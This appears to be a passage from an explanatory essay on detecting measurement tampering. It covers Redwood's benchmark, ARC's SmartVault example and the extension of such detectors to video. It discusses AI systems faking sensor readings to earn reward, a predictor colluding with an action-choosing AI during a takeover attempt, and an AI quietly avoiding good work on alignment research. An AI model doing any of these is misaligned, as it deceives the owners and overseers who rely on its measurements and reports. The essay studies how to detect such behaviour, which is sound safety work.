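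The right standard depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In the post, measurements are used to reward an AI over many training episodes. Each missed case of tampering earns the AI one undeserved reward, and some of these are acceptable as long as the detectors learn from them and eventually drive tampering down to zero. The post's example is an AI that runs a power plant and might hack the electricity meters, or buy electricity and resell it instead of generating any. A few days of false meter readings would be a nuisance, but the owner could recover.

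The SmartVault's owner may lose the diamond to a single plan. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* treats such high-stakes failures as a separate problem, and suggests checking forecasts before the AI acts. The detectors could do this, since none of them needs the actual readings to score a new case. But the researchers don't know how reliable such a check could be, and they worry especially that it might fail exactly when an AI attempts a takeover, for example because the predictor is colluding with the AI that chooses the actions. A detector's average score is very weak evidence about such cases, so ARC seems right to insist on the worst case here.

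Redwood's standard is more sensible for training, because a developer has to reward something in the meantime and a detector that catches most tampering is better than none. Waiting for perfect labels wouldn't provide certainty either, since Friedl and colleagues showed that correct feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honesty.

A researcher who had used the benchmark later reviewed the post and questioned its importance on other grounds, doubting that anyone could build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI to do. Redwood's researchers accept part of this. They expect measurements to cover only concrete, short-term outcomes, probably within about a week of the action, and admit that some outcomes would be hard or expensive to measure. Their example is AI alignment research, where people might recognise a full solution but be very bad at judging the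 steps towards it. An AI could then avoid doing good work without tampering with any sensors.

This objection is a bigger problem for Redwood's claim than an exotic counterexample would be, because it concerns ordinary tasks. It matters less for the vault, where a visitor can pick up the diamond and test it. The reviewer still considered tampering an important problem and the benchmark a useful way to test methods, and was disappointed that so few people had taken it up.

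### From text and code to video

Redwood's argument can work with one camera instead of several separate instruments, because a video contains many details that have to fit together. A clumsy fake might have a shadow in the wrong place or a jump between frames. A fake video can go wrong in many more ways than three yes-or-no readings.

But those mistakes are harder to find in video. In the diamond dataset, a computer can tell that three readings disagree. In a video, a person or another model has to notice the misplaced shadow, so the training examples of failed tampering include only the attempts that somebody noticed. A probe trained on them could easily learn to predict whether a viewer would notice something wrong, which is how the probe failed on the altered stories. Staging failed tampering would help, because the owner would then know about attempts that no viewer had spotted.

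A video predictor's forecast may also contradict itself without any tampering if the predictor fails to keep track of a hidden object, as V-JEPA 2 did in Xie and Alanwar's tests. The owner would therefore do better to look for contradictions in recorded footage and use the predictor only for its activations.

The text models' task was also easier because the programs and stories described the tampering step by step. The vault's predictor is given earlier footage and a long list of instructions to motors and locks, and it must infer that these instructions will end with a screen in front of the lens. Redwood's weakest results came from datasets where the models predicted the measurements poorly, so a detector for video will probably need a very good predictor.

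ACE has worked at least on still pictures. Daniels and colleagues used ACE to train two classifiers on photographs in which waterbirds usually appear against water and land birds against land. The only labels were for the type of bird. One classifier identified the bird correctly in 92.8% of test photographs, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. The other learned to identify the background, with 90.7% accuracy.

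Both the bird and the background are visible in those photographs. But with a perfect screen, the footage is the same whether or not the diamond is there, so two classifiers that saw only the footage would have no basis for disagreeing. They would have to find the difference in the planned actions or in the predictor's activations, and neither Redwood nor Daniels and colleagues tested whether they could do this with video.
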